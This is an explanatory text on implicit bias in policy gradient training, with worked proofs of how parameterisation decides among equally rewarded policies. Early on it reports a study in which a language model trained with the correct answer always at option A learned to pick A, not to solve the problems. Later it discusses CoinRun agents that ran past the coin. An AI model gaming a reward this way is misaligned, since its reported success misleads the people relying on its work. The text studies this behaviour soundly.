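# Implicit bias in policy gradient training and the role of parameterisation

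## Why reward alone does not settle which policy is learned

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by rewarding what it does. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Policy gradient methods adjust the numbers that determine the policy, called its parameters, in small steps so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Many different policies can earn the same reward, so which one training reaches depends on the starting policy, the update rule and the parameterisation, which is the function that turns parameters into probabilities. Implicit bias is a training method's tendency to reach one solution rather than another when both score equally well on the objective.

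Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school maths problems into 1,266 four-option questions and put the right answer at option A every time. They then trained language models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with GRPO, a policy gradient method. The reward contained no errors, because models earned it only for choosing the correct option and using the required format. But always choosing A earned exactly as much as working out the answer. On 135 held-out questions with shuffled options, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A about 99% of the time and got roughly 26% right, close to guessing. The same model got 67% right when trained on shuffled options. Larger Qwen2.5 models trained with A always correct mostly continued to solve the problems.

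### Returns, advantages and the policy gradient

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (situations), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that those probabilities don't depend on earlier history. The simplest version for language models has one step, in which the prompt is the state and the whole output is the action.

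The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.9, gives a return of 10 (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The value of a state is the expected return from following the policy from that state. The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it and then following the policy, minus the value of the state, so a positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's current average.

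REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient algorithm, plays out an episode and then makes this change for each action taken:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ ln π(a | s)

Each update moves the parameters θ in the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of action a in state s, scaled by a small step size α and the return G that followed the action. A positive return makes the action more likely, and a negative return makes it less likely. A step based on a single episode is noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline from G to reduce the noise. Any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average step unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions always sum to one. If the baseline is the state's value, the difference between G and the baseline is an estimate of the advantage.

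Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact gradient that these noisy steps approximate:

∇V = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A(s, a) · ∇ ln π(a | s) ]

Here V is the expected return and A is the advantage. The average E runs over the states the current policy visits, with later visits discounted, and over the actions it takes there. Reward enters only through A. The factor ∇ ln π comes from the parameterisation, and the weighting of states comes from the current policy.

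### Ties, unvisited situations and unfinished training

Reward alone does not determine which policy is learned when optimal actions tie. If two actions in a state are equally good and no other action is better, any split of probability between them is also optimal. Whole policies can tie too. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) includes a decision process with seven states and two actions in each, which gives 128 deterministic policies. Four of these share the highest long-run average reward. They differ in how much reward they collect before settling into their long-run behaviour, but this does not affect the average.

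Reward also does not settle how a policy behaves in situations that never occur in training. The gradient weights each state by how often the policy visits it, so unvisited states contribute nothing, and behaviour in them depends on the starting policy and on the side effects of updates made for other states. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent whose training labels are always correct. The agent may learn to predict correct labels, or to predict the labels that a human engineer would give, and both policies are optimal on the training distribution. Language models are routinely used in situations that training did not cover. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that developers train them on a curated set of tasks and expect the gains to carry over to a broader and qualitatively different range of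 uses.

Finally, training may stop before it reaches any optimum. Chi and colleagues report that plain policy gradient with a softmax policy (defined below) always converges to an optimal policy eventually, given exact gradients and a suitable step size. They also report a hardness theorem showing that, for some decision processes, the number of steps needed to get even moderately close grows at least exponentially, and faster in the worst constructions. A finite run therefore produces some policy along the training path, and that path depends on more than the reward.

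The multiple-choice experiment has two of these gaps. On the training questions, solving and always choosing A lead to the same letter, so the two policies' final answers differ only on questions that training never presents. Different reasoning before the answer can also be tied in reward. Mishra and colleagues rewarded only the format and the final letter, so a sound derivation ending in A earned no more than a muddled one.

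### The maximum-margin example

The standard example of implicit bias comes from supervised learning. In it, some flat boundary through the origin perfectly separates the points labelled +1 from those labelled −1. A linear classifier with weight vector w predicts the label of a point x as the sign of w·x. The logistic loss of the point is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the label times w·x and is positive when the prediction is right. Many directions of w separate the points, and along each of them the loss falls towards zero as w grows longer, without reaching zero at any finite w.

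Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent tends towards the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, even though the loss has no term for margin. This classifier's boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest points. The theorem holds for every separable data set and any starting point, provided that the step size is small enough and the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does. After t steps the weight vector is ŵ ln t plus a remainder that grows much more slowly, if at all. Here ŵ is the shortest vector for which m is at least 1 on every point.

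Each point's contribution to the gradient is scaled by about e^(−m). If two points have m equal to 2 and 4, the scale factor is about seven times larger for the nearer one. If w then doubles in length without turning, the values become 4 and 8, and the factor is about 55 times larger for the nearer point. As w keeps growing, the points closest to the boundary supply practically the whole gradient, and w comes to be a sum of those points with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin solution. The starting weights stop mattering because the total of the later updates becomes far larger than they are.

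The selected solution affects performance on new data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, notes that some separating directions generalise well and others do not, and that standard bounds guarantee good generalisation for large margins. But gradient descent approaches its limit, the maximum-margin direction, very slowly. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while for almost all data sets the distance from that direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore only about halves the distance, and a real run may stop well short of the limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes late training as a growing norm and a slow rotation towards the limit.

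The selection also depends on choices that seem minor. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises a margin that uses a different measure of length. Soudry and colleagues note that adding a constant feature to the data, the usual way to let the boundary move off the origin, leads gradient descent to a slightly different boundary from the ordinary maximum-margin one. *Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which convolutional and fully connected linear networks lead to different solutions even though they represent the same linear functions. The starting point can also have a permanent effect. In linear regression with more unknowns than data points, gradient descent from zero finds the solution of minimum length, and a different start generally leads to a different solution.

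Some results are less precise than the theorem on separable data. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) distinguishes strong implicit bias, where training converges to the minimum-norm solution, from a weak form that only favours smaller norms, and relies on the weak form for its argument about reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also differs greatly from supervised learning, because an agent's current policy determines which states and actions it will learn from next, whereas a classifier learns from a fixed data set. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, call implicit bias "far less understood" in this setting.

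### Statistical bias, regularisation and inductive bias

A gradient estimate has statistical bias when its average over many samples differs from the true gradient. Many popular implementations have such a bias because they omit the discount factor when weighting states. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show the effect in a process with two states that the agent cannot tell apart. To earn a reward, the agent must take one action in the first state and the other action in the second, so the best policy chooses each with probability one half. Training with the biased estimate instead converges to a policy that chooses the first action with probability γ/(1 + γ). When γ is 0.5, this probability is one third, and the agent loses about 11% of the attainable return. The reward in this example does determine a single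 best policy, and training misses it because the gradient estimate is wrong, whereas implicit bias remains even when every gradient is exact.

Explicit regularisation changes the objective. An entropy bonus adds a reward for spreading probability over actions, and a KL penalty subtracts an amount that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy. With an entropy bonus of strength τ, the optimal policy becomes unique, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is an action's expected return including future bonuses. Actions with equal Q then get equal probability because this maximises the objective. The finished policy may not show whether a preference came from explicit regularisation or implicit bias, so one has to know what the training objective contained to tell them apart. Soudry and colleagues point to earlier work in which a vanishingly small explicit penalty on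 the length of w led to the same maximum-margin classifier that gradient descent finds with no penalty.

Inductive bias, in the wide sense, covers everything that makes a learner generalise one way rather than another, including its architecture and the features it learns most easily. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term this way in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. They suggest that "move right" was easier to learn than "get the coin". This is plausible, but the result does not show how much of the preference came from the update rule, the network or the levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, so the data clearly mattered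 a good deal.

### Parameterisations and the natural gradient

The simplest parameterisation is the direct one, in which each probability is a parameter. After every step, the algorithm has to project the parameters back so that they stay non-negative and sum to one.

A softmax policy gives each action a score, or logit, and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The scores can take any value, so gradient updates need no projection. In the tabular form, every action in every state has its own score, and the gradient on that score is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage.

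Parameterisation can change the gradient even when the policy and rewards stay the same. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. When both actions are equally likely, the softmax gradient on the better action's score is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. When the better action has a probability of only 0.001, the gradient is about 0.001, roughly 250 times smaller. Under the direct parameterisation, the gradient on the better action's probability is 1 in both cases. This example does not cover actions with equal rewards.

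Each action's probability can also be the square of a weight, with the squares summing to one. A small change to a weight near zero barely changes its square, so the probabilities of rare actions respond weakly, as they do under softmax, though by a different rule.

Each action's score is a weighted sum of features, so a step that raises one action's score also changes the score of every other action with the same features. A step can also change scores in other states that share these features, including states the agent has never visited.

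Neural networks replace the table of scores with a function that computes the scores from the input. Each weight can affect behaviour in many situations at once, and which situations are affected together changes as the network learns. Language models are softmax policies of this kind.

The natural policy gradient rescales the ordinary gradient so that step length reflects the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its parameters. The rescaling uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to each parameter. For a tabular softmax policy, the update multiplies each action's old probability by exp(ηQ/(1 − γ)), where η is the step size, Q is the action's expected return and γ is the discount factor, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

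### What proofs, experiments and measurements can establish

A proof shows which policy training selects, or rules some policies out, in every case that meets its assumptions. Those assumptions are often restrictive. Chi and colleagues assume exact gradients and values throughout their analysis of policy gradients, and limit theorems describe training that never ends. A theorem can also cover less than it appears to. Zhang and colleagues derive exact laws for how an optimiser setting divides a single update among a network's parameters, but they warn that these laws do not determine where a whole training run ends up.

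Theorems about simple models can still guide tests on larger ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on how machine learning research should proceed, uses the maximum-margin result as an example. If something similar happens in deep networks, the normalised margin should keep rising after the training error reaches zero, which researchers can track. Earlier experiments on small image-recognition networks found this growth. This supports the proposed mechanism in the networks tested, but does not extend the theorem to them.

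Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this in a simpler maze with more than 1,000 agents, varying only the random seed within each set of runs. On a black background, agents trained to reach a yellow line split roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference. Much of the variation depended on whether an agent had learned to detect yellow through the red or the green channel of the image, which did not affect the reward. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The seed set both the network's starting weights and the training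 mazes, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the starting policy from that of the data.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that nobody could feasibly repeat such a study on a frontier model, and that a finding about one trained model might not hold after retraining with another seed. Measurements of large models have this weakness and seldom isolate a cause, but they concern the systems people actually build. Mishra and colleagues' comparison across models has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Their shuffled-option control shows that the position of the answers produced the collapse to A, but the models that collapsed differ from those that kept solving the problems in size and, across families, also in architecture and earlier training. A model that already solves most of the problems gets nearly full reward from the first step and may have little pressure to change. In that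 case, the starting policy would explain its resistance to collapse at least as well as the parameterisation would.

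## Proofs for a single decision with tied best actions

The simplest setting with a tie is a single decision with no later consequences. The example below has three actions with rewards (1, 1, 0) and a starting policy of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Expected reward is π₁ + π₂, so every policy that never takes the third action is optimal, however it divides probability between the first two. Training uses exact gradients and very small steps, and training time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

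### How the parameterisation steers the policy

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the policy with respect to the parameters. It has one row for each action and one column for each parameter, and each entry gives the change in that action's probability per unit change in that parameter. Let r be the list of rewards, which is also the gradient of expected reward with respect to the probabilities. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is Jᵀr. A small parameter step changes the policy by J times that step, so the policy moves according to

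dπ/dt = J Jᵀ r

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, derive the same equation for a general loss. The parameterisation enters the equation only through JJᵀ. For the same gain in reward, training moves the policy further in directions where a small change in the parameters produces a large change in the policy.

JJᵀ can also move the policy in a direction that does not change expected reward. The first two actions are tied, so r has no component along (1, −1, 0), which moves probability from the second action to the first. But JJᵀr can have such a component, and training then shifts the balance between the tied actions as a side effect of removing the third.

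Three of the four methods below involve the same matrix, F = diag(π) − ππᵀ. Its diagonal entry for action a is π(a)(1 − π(a)), and its off-diagonal entry for actions a and b is −π(a)π(b). Multiplying r by F gives each action's probability times its advantage.

| Method | Matrix that multiplies r | Share of the third action's first loss that goes to the first action | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
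| Direct probabilities | I − ⅓11ᵀ | 50% | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
| Squared weights | 4F | 62.5% | (0.625, 0.375, 0) |
| Softmax, natural gradient | F | 62.5% | (0.625, 0.375, 0) |
| Softmax, plain gradient | F² | 82% | (1, 0, 0) |

All four final policies earn the maximum reward of 1.

### Direct probabilities, squared weights and the natural gradient

With direct probabilities, we subtract the average entry of r, 2/3, from each entry to keep the sum at one, so the policy moves along (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). It reaches (0.6, 0.4, 0) at t = 0.3 and stays there because projection cancels any further step. The gap between the tied actions remains 0.2 throughout, and the end point is the optimal policy closest to the start in Euclidean distance. A step large enough to overshoot this policy is projected back to it.

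Liu, Chen and Wei (2023), in *On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient under Hadamard Parameterization*, study policies that write each probability π as a squared weight, θ². The gradient along the sphere of allowed weights is 2θA for each action, where A is the action's advantage, so π changes at rate 4πA. Tied actions have the same advantage, so they grow by the same percentage and keep their starting ratio of 5 to 3. They therefore gain 0.125 and 0.075 of the 0.2 that the third action loses.

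Large steps also preserve the ratio. The finite update that Liu and colleagues derive multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the action only through its advantage, so tied actions get the same factor. A weight of zero stays at zero under this update however good the action is, so they require every starting weight to be non-zero.

The natural gradient for a softmax policy replaces JJᵀ with JF⁻¹Jᵀ, inverting F only in directions that change the policy. For softmax, J equals F, so the product is also F. Each logit rises at a rate equal to its action's reward, so the probabilities of tied actions keep their ratio. The policy follows the same path as under squared weights, at a quarter of the speed. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* identifies the policy's equation of motion as the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which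 a type's share of a population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average.

Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar (2024), in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*, give a general description of the end point. A linear program maximises a linear function over a region with flat sides, and choosing among three actions is a small example. They prove that this kind of flow ends at the optimal point with the smallest KL divergence from the start. For a final policy (p, 1 − p, 0), that divergence is

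p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.3)

which is smallest at p = 0.625, where it equals about 0.2231. The direct-probability result has a divergence of 0.2245, hardly more, while always taking the first action has 0.693. Müller and colleagues also prove that the remaining divergence eventually shrinks exponentially, even when several optima tie.

The same analysis connects implicit bias with explicit regularisation. At every time t, the policy on the natural gradient path is the one that maximises expected reward minus 1/t times the KL divergence from the initial policy. At t = 2, for instance, both policies are about (0.605, 0.363, 0.033). Stopping early therefore gives the same policy as adding a KL penalty and solving the penalised problem completely, at least for a single decision with exact gradients.

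### When a parameterisation amounts to a choice of distance

Direct probabilities and squared weights both lead to the nearest optimal policy, but under different measures of distance. This is characteristic of mirror descent, which balances improvement against distance from the current policy, as defined by a convex function. Li and colleagues show that small-step gradient descent on the parameters is mirror descent on the outputs if JJᵀ is always the inverse of the second-derivative matrix of some convex function. Squared weights, before the sum is fixed at one, have JJᵀ = 4 diag(π). This corresponds to negative entropy, which defines distance as the KL divergence. When the parameters are the outputs themselves, the corresponding function is squared length, which gives ordinary distance.

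Li and colleagues use this to identify the solution for linear regression with more unknowns than data points. If training converges to an exact fit, that fit has the smallest value of the convex function among all exact fits. The function depends on the parameterisation and the starting point, but not on the data or the loss.

Their main condition is that the parameterisation "commutes", meaning that following the gradient of one output for a while and then the gradient of another leads to the same place as following them in the opposite order. The condition holds if every output has its own parameters. It fails for matrix factorisation, in which the weight matrix is the product of two smaller ones. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, no mirror descent reproduces gradient descent on such models.

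Plain softmax also fails the condition with three or more actions. Every logit affects every probability, so the test gives a non-zero result for two actions with different probabilities. Li and colleagues' theorems then imply that no single distance can account for plain softmax training across all starting policies and all sequences of rewards.

Conversely, Amid and Warmuth (2020), in *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent*, gave a framework for rewriting mirror descent updates as gradient descent on different parameters. Li and colleagues later proved that a suitable parameterisation always exists when steps are infinitely small. Attributing a bias to the parameterisation rather than the update rule can therefore be arbitrary. For example, the natural gradient on softmax scores and the plain gradient on squared weights follow the same path, and where training ends is determined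 only by the parameterisation and update rule together.

### Why plain softmax favours the likelier action

Under plain gradient ascent, each softmax logit changes at a rate equal to its action's probability times that action's advantage. At the start of the example, the average reward is 0.8, so both good actions have an advantage of 0.2. The first logit rises at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the second rises at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the third falls at 0.16.

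Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes what it learns, explains the consequence by a feedback loop. The more likely of two equally good actions gets the larger update, which makes it even more likely and enlarges its next update relative to the other action's. The logarithm of π₁/π₂ grows at rate (π₁ − π₂)A, where A is the advantage that the two actions share. This rate is positive as long as the first action is more likely and some worse action still has nonzero probability. The natural gradient divides out the probability factor, so it has no such loop.

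The long-run outcome follows from a change of variables in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures*. Write v for exp(−logit) and Z for the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so that an action's probability is 1/(vZ). Then

dv/dt = −v · πA = −A/Z

The last expression contains the action's advantage but not its probability, so v falls at the same rate for tied actions and the difference between their values of v never changes. If the starting logits are the logarithms of the starting probabilities, v begins at (2, 3.33, 5), and the difference between the tied actions stays at 4/3.

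Proposition 2.1 of that paper states the general result for a mixture of fixed policies whose weights come from a softmax. Each component policy's expected reward plays the role of an action's reward. Provided the rewards are not all equal, the proposition makes two claims about small-step training with exact gradients:

- The weight of every component with less than the maximum reward tends to zero.
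- If two components both have the maximum reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller strictly increases throughout training.

A ratio can keep increasing and still level off, and the paper does not settle whether several of the best components can remain in the limit. A second conserved quantity, the sum of the logits, resolves this. By the paper's formula for the gradient, the logits' rates of change add up to the average advantage, which is zero under any policy, so the sum of the logits is constant. In the example, the product v₁v₂v₃ therefore stays at 33.3.

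The proof of the proposition shows that v₃ grows without limit, so the product v₁v₂ shrinks to zero. Since v₂ always exceeds v₁ by 4/3, v₁ goes to zero and v₂ tends to 4/3. The ratio π₂/π₁ equals v₁/v₂, so it also goes to zero, and the policy tends to (1, 0, 0). The argument extends to any number of actions. In the limit, all probability goes to the best action that was most likely at the start, or is split equally if several best actions tied for most likely.

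The second action loses almost all of its probability even though it always earns the maximum reward and its logit never falls. Its probability first rises, to about 0.308 near t = 3, because the third action is losing so much probability. After that, the first action's logit rises fast enough that both other actions lose probability.

### How slowly the losing action disappears

The two good actions have the same advantage, which equals the probability π₃ of the bad action. As the policy improves, this advantage shrinks, so the feedback loop slows down.

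The conserved quantities give the rate. Late in training, v₂ is about 4/3, v₃ is about 25/v₁, and Z is about 1/v₁. Substituting these into the equation for v₁ gives dv₁/dt ≈ −v₁³/25, so v₁ ≈ √(12.5/t). The second action's probability is then about 2.65/√t, and the third's is about 1/(2t). Solving the equations without these approximations gives the following values.

| Training time t | First action | Second action | Third action |
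|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.812 | 0.182 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.924 | 0.075 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 0.00005 |

By t = 100, expected reward is above 0.99 and its graph would look flat, but the policy still takes the second action nearly one time in five. With a step size of 0.1, reaching t = 10,000 takes 100,000 updates, and the policy still takes that action 2.6% of the time. A mixed policy after a long run is therefore consistent with a theorem that the policy converges to one action.

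When the tied actions start with nearly equal probabilities, training takes much longer to make one clearly more likely than the other. From starting probabilities of (0.401, 0.399, 0.2), the first action needs about 8 million units of training time to become twice as likely as the second, so a run stopped at a realistic point would show a nearly even split between them.

The square-root rate also requires exactly one worse action. With m worse actions, the same calculation gives a losing share that falls like t^(−m/(m + 1)). The exponent is −2/3 for two worse actions and approaches −1 as m grows, so the decline is still far slower than exponential.

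Liu and colleagues report a related contrast in how fast reward improves. With softmax policy gradient and a constant step size, the shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/k after k steps in the worst case. They prove that the shortfall eventually shrinks exponentially with squared weights.

### Escort policies between squared weights and softmax

Geodesic lists other parameterisations as an open question for its account of amplification. Escort policies, which Liu and colleagues describe from earlier work, give a partial answer. An escort policy makes each action's probability proportional to |θ|ᵖ for a fixed power p. With p = 2, it is a normalised form of squared weights, and it produces exactly the same sequence of policies as squared weights if the step sizes are suitably adjusted.

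For other powers, the small-step gradient on a weight is pπA/θ. Two quantities then stay constant during training. One is the sum of the squared weights. The other, for tied actions and any p except 2, is the difference between their values of θ²⁻ᵖ. Together these determine the final policy in the example:

| Power p | First action's final probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.665 |
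| 10 | 0.867 |

Powers above 2 amplify the initial lead, and powers below 2 reduce it. As the power p increases, the result approaches that of plain softmax. But for any fixed power, the constant sum of squares keeps the weights finite, so the second action keeps some probability in the limit. Softmax drives that probability to zero because one logit can grow without bound. Amplification therefore depends on the parameterisation, and fewer parameterisations eliminate a tied action entirely.

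### What the assumptions leave out

Practical training estimates the gradient from samples. With exact gradients and softmax, two tied actions that start with equal probability stay equal. With sampled gradients, the action sampled more often gets the larger update, and Geodesic's simulations from such a start moved towards different actions in different runs. Sampling also disturbs the ratio that squared weights and the natural gradient otherwise preserve, because an estimate from a few samples gives tied actions unequal credit.

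Some language model training compares each output's reward with the average reward of a group of outputs for the same prompt. If every output in the group earns the same reward, the reward part of the update is zero. At t = 100 in the softmax example, only about 5% of groups of eight would contain a failure. The exact calculation makes a tiny change at every step, whereas sampled training would make larger changes occasionally. Rescaling rewards within each group would alter the size of those changes.

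The results also assume an exact tie. If the second action earned 1.01 instead of 1, all four methods would eventually choose it every time. But under plain softmax, it would not overtake the first action until about t = 400, when the third action's probability is already down to roughly 0.2%. The starting policy can therefore decide the outcome of a finite run even when only one policy is best.

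Direct probabilities, squared weights and the natural gradient reach the same end points with finite steps as in the small-step limit. For plain softmax, the difference in v is no longer exactly constant, but each exact-gradient step still widens the logit gap between tied actions with unequal probabilities, so the ratio of those probabilities keeps growing. Other parameterisations have no such guarantee in general, and Amid and Warmuth leave open when finite updates closely track their small-step versions.

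Sharing parameters between actions can reverse the result. Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of features, and each action's feature vector has length one. The first and third actions' vectors have an inner product of 0.5, and the second action's vector is orthogonal to both. Each logit then changes at a rate equal to its action's probability times advantage, plus half the same product for any action with overlapping features. At the start, the first logit rises at 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02, and the second at 0.06. The first rises more slowly because the update that lowers the bad third action's logit also pushes down the first action's logit.

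The logarithm of π₁/π₂ then changes at rate π₃(0.5π₁ − 1.5π₂). The first action wins only if it starts more than three times as likely as the second. From (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the policy tends to (0, 1, 0), even though the second action started less likely than the first. With shared features, an action that resembles a failing one can lose to an action that started less likely.

In a neural network, different weights can produce the same policy but different values of JJᵀ. Li and colleagues point out that if training can reach more than one such setting of the weights, no fixed convex function can describe its path. The starting probabilities alone may therefore not be enough to predict which tied action ends up most likely, because two networks that begin with identical policies can respond differently to the same reward. When there are many situations to learn from, the result also depends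 on how much weight the training method gives each one.

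## Proofs for sequential decisions under natural gradients

In sequential decisions, an action also affects which state comes next. Two actions can therefore be equally good if the agent acts optimally afterwards, but unequal if it still makes mistakes. Training passes through many imperfect policies on the way to an optimal one, so actions that are equally good under the optimal policy often differ in value during training.

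The most precise results on implicit bias in sequential decisions are for the natural policy gradient with a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate score for every action in every state. Müller and colleagues count the natural gradient and its close relatives PPO and TRPO among the most popular policy optimisation methods, with uses that include training language models. The theorems below apply to the idealised tabular version.

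### The update as mirror descent

In every state s, the tabular natural gradient follows the update given earlier:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp(η Q(s, a))

Here η absorbs the factor 1/(1 − γ).

The same rule comes from a small optimisation problem. In each state, choose the probabilities p that maximise

η Σ p(a) Q(s, a) − KL(p, π_old(· | s))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another does not change the objective. The quantity ηQ(s, a) − ln(p(a)/π_old(a | s)) therefore has the same value for every action, and rearranging gives the update. This is mirror descent with KL divergence as the measure of distance.

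The ordinary gradient weights each state by how often the policy visits it. The natural gradient measures step length with the same weights, so they cancel. With exact values, how often a state is visited therefore doesn't affect how fast the policy changes there.

Each step changes the log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities by η times the difference in their Q values. In a single decision, tied actions always have the same Q, so their ratio stays constant. In a sequential problem, Q depends on how well the current policy acts later, so the ratio changes until the two Q values are equal.

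### An easy branch and a hard branch

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B, receives no immediate reward, and then takes one more action before the episode ends. A leads to a state where both actions earn 1. B leads to a state where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. The starting policy is uniform in every state and the discount factor is 0.9. Once the agent has learned to take the rewarded action after B, both branches return 0.9, so any probability of choosing A is optimal.

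Let x be the probability of the rewarded action after B. With very small steps, its log-odds rise at rate 1, so x = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t is the number of steps times the step size. A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.9x, so the log-odds of A over B rise at rate 0.9(1 − x), for a total increase of 0.9 ln 2 over training. The final odds are 2^0.9, or about 1.87 to 1, and the policy takes A with probability 0.651.

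| Training time t | Rewarded action after B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.650 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.651 |

A gains its lead over B while the agent is still making mistakes after choosing B. When the mistakes stop, the two branches have equal values and the update no longer changes the split between them, so A keeps its lead.

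### The closest optimal policy in the Kakade divergence

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, identify the limit for any finite problem of this kind. They measure the distance between a policy π and the starting policy π₀ with what they call the Kakade divergence, after Sham Kakade, who introduced the natural policy gradient:

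D(π, π₀) = Σ d(s) · KL(π(· | s), π₀(· | s))

The sum is over states, and the weight d(s) is the discounted share of time that π spends in state s, or (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s). The weights are computed under π rather than π₀, so a departure from the starting policy gets little weight in states that π rarely visits.

Their theorem assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps, a starting policy that gives every action some probability, and an environment in which every such policy can reach every state. Under these conditions the natural gradient converges to

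π* = the optimal policy with the smallest D(π, π₀)

In the two-branch example, let p be the probability of A. Leaving out the common factor 1 − γ, the divergence of an optimal policy that stays uniform after A is

p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) + 0.9 (1 − p) ln 2

The first two terms measure how far the first choice departs from an even split. The last measures the departure from the uniform policy after B, which counts only in episodes where the agent chooses B. The total is smallest at p = 0.651, where it equals 0.264. It is 0.312 for an even split and 0.693 if the agent always chooses A. The theorem thus gives the same answer as adding up the updates.

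The Kakade divergence is not convex in general, so the standard mirror descent proofs do not apply directly. Müller and Cayci instead describe each policy by its state-action distribution, the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state. Expected reward is linear in that distribution, so the problem becomes a linear program. As a function of these distributions, the Kakade divergence is a conditional KL divergence, which has the convexity required for the proof.

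They then prove that the policy at time t is the one that maximises

R(π) − (1/t) · D(π, π₀)

where R is the discounted reward, normalised by 1 − γ. The limit follows in a few lines. The policy at time t does at least as well on this penalised objective as any optimal policy, although its reward R is no higher. Its divergence from the start must therefore be no larger than that of any optimal policy. As t grows the penalty on R disappears, so the limit is optimal, and it is still at least as close to the start as every other optimal policy.

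Early stopping is thus equivalent to a KL penalty for sequences of decisions, as it was for a single decision. Stopping at time t gives the exact solution of a problem with penalty strength 1/t, provided the penalty covers every state the policy visits and is measured relative to the starting policy.

A weak penalty reduces reward very little but still determines the choice between optimal policies. At strength 0.1, the best penalised policy in the example loses about 0.00001 of the return and takes A with probability about 0.651. Müller and Cayci prove that this loss generally shrinks exponentially as the penalty weakens, at a rate set by the smallest gap between an optimal and a non-optimal action.

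The policy approaches its limit at the same exponential rate, so a long run of the natural gradient should end near the policy given by the theorem. There is no such assurance for plain softmax training, where the probability of the losing one of two tied actions may decrease only like 1/√t.

### How later difficulty changes earlier choices

Working backwards through the problem turns the theorem into a rule for each state. Let C(s) be the smallest discounted divergence that an optimal policy must still incur from state s onwards. Among the optimal actions, the limit satisfies

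π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(−γ C(s′))

where s′ is the next state, and C is averaged over next states if the outcome is random. In a single decision there is no later cost, so tied actions keep their starting ratio. In a longer problem, the limit favours actions that lead to places where the starting policy already behaves nearly optimally.

The effect can be large when a route requires several correct choices in a row. Suppose B leads to five successive states, each with one right action out of two, while A leads to five states where either action will do. Both routes give the same reward at the end. B incurs a penalty of ln 2, discounted, in each of its five states, so the final odds in favour of A are 2^(0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590), or nearly 13 to 1. The policy takes A about 93% of the time, even though it has learned to complete B without error.

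Earlier training can remove most of this preference. In the original two-step example, if the starting policy already takes the rewarded action 90% of the time after B, the limiting policy chooses A with probability only 0.524, even though the starting probabilities at the first choice are the same as before. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how the starting policy behaves in later states as well as in the state where the tie occurs.

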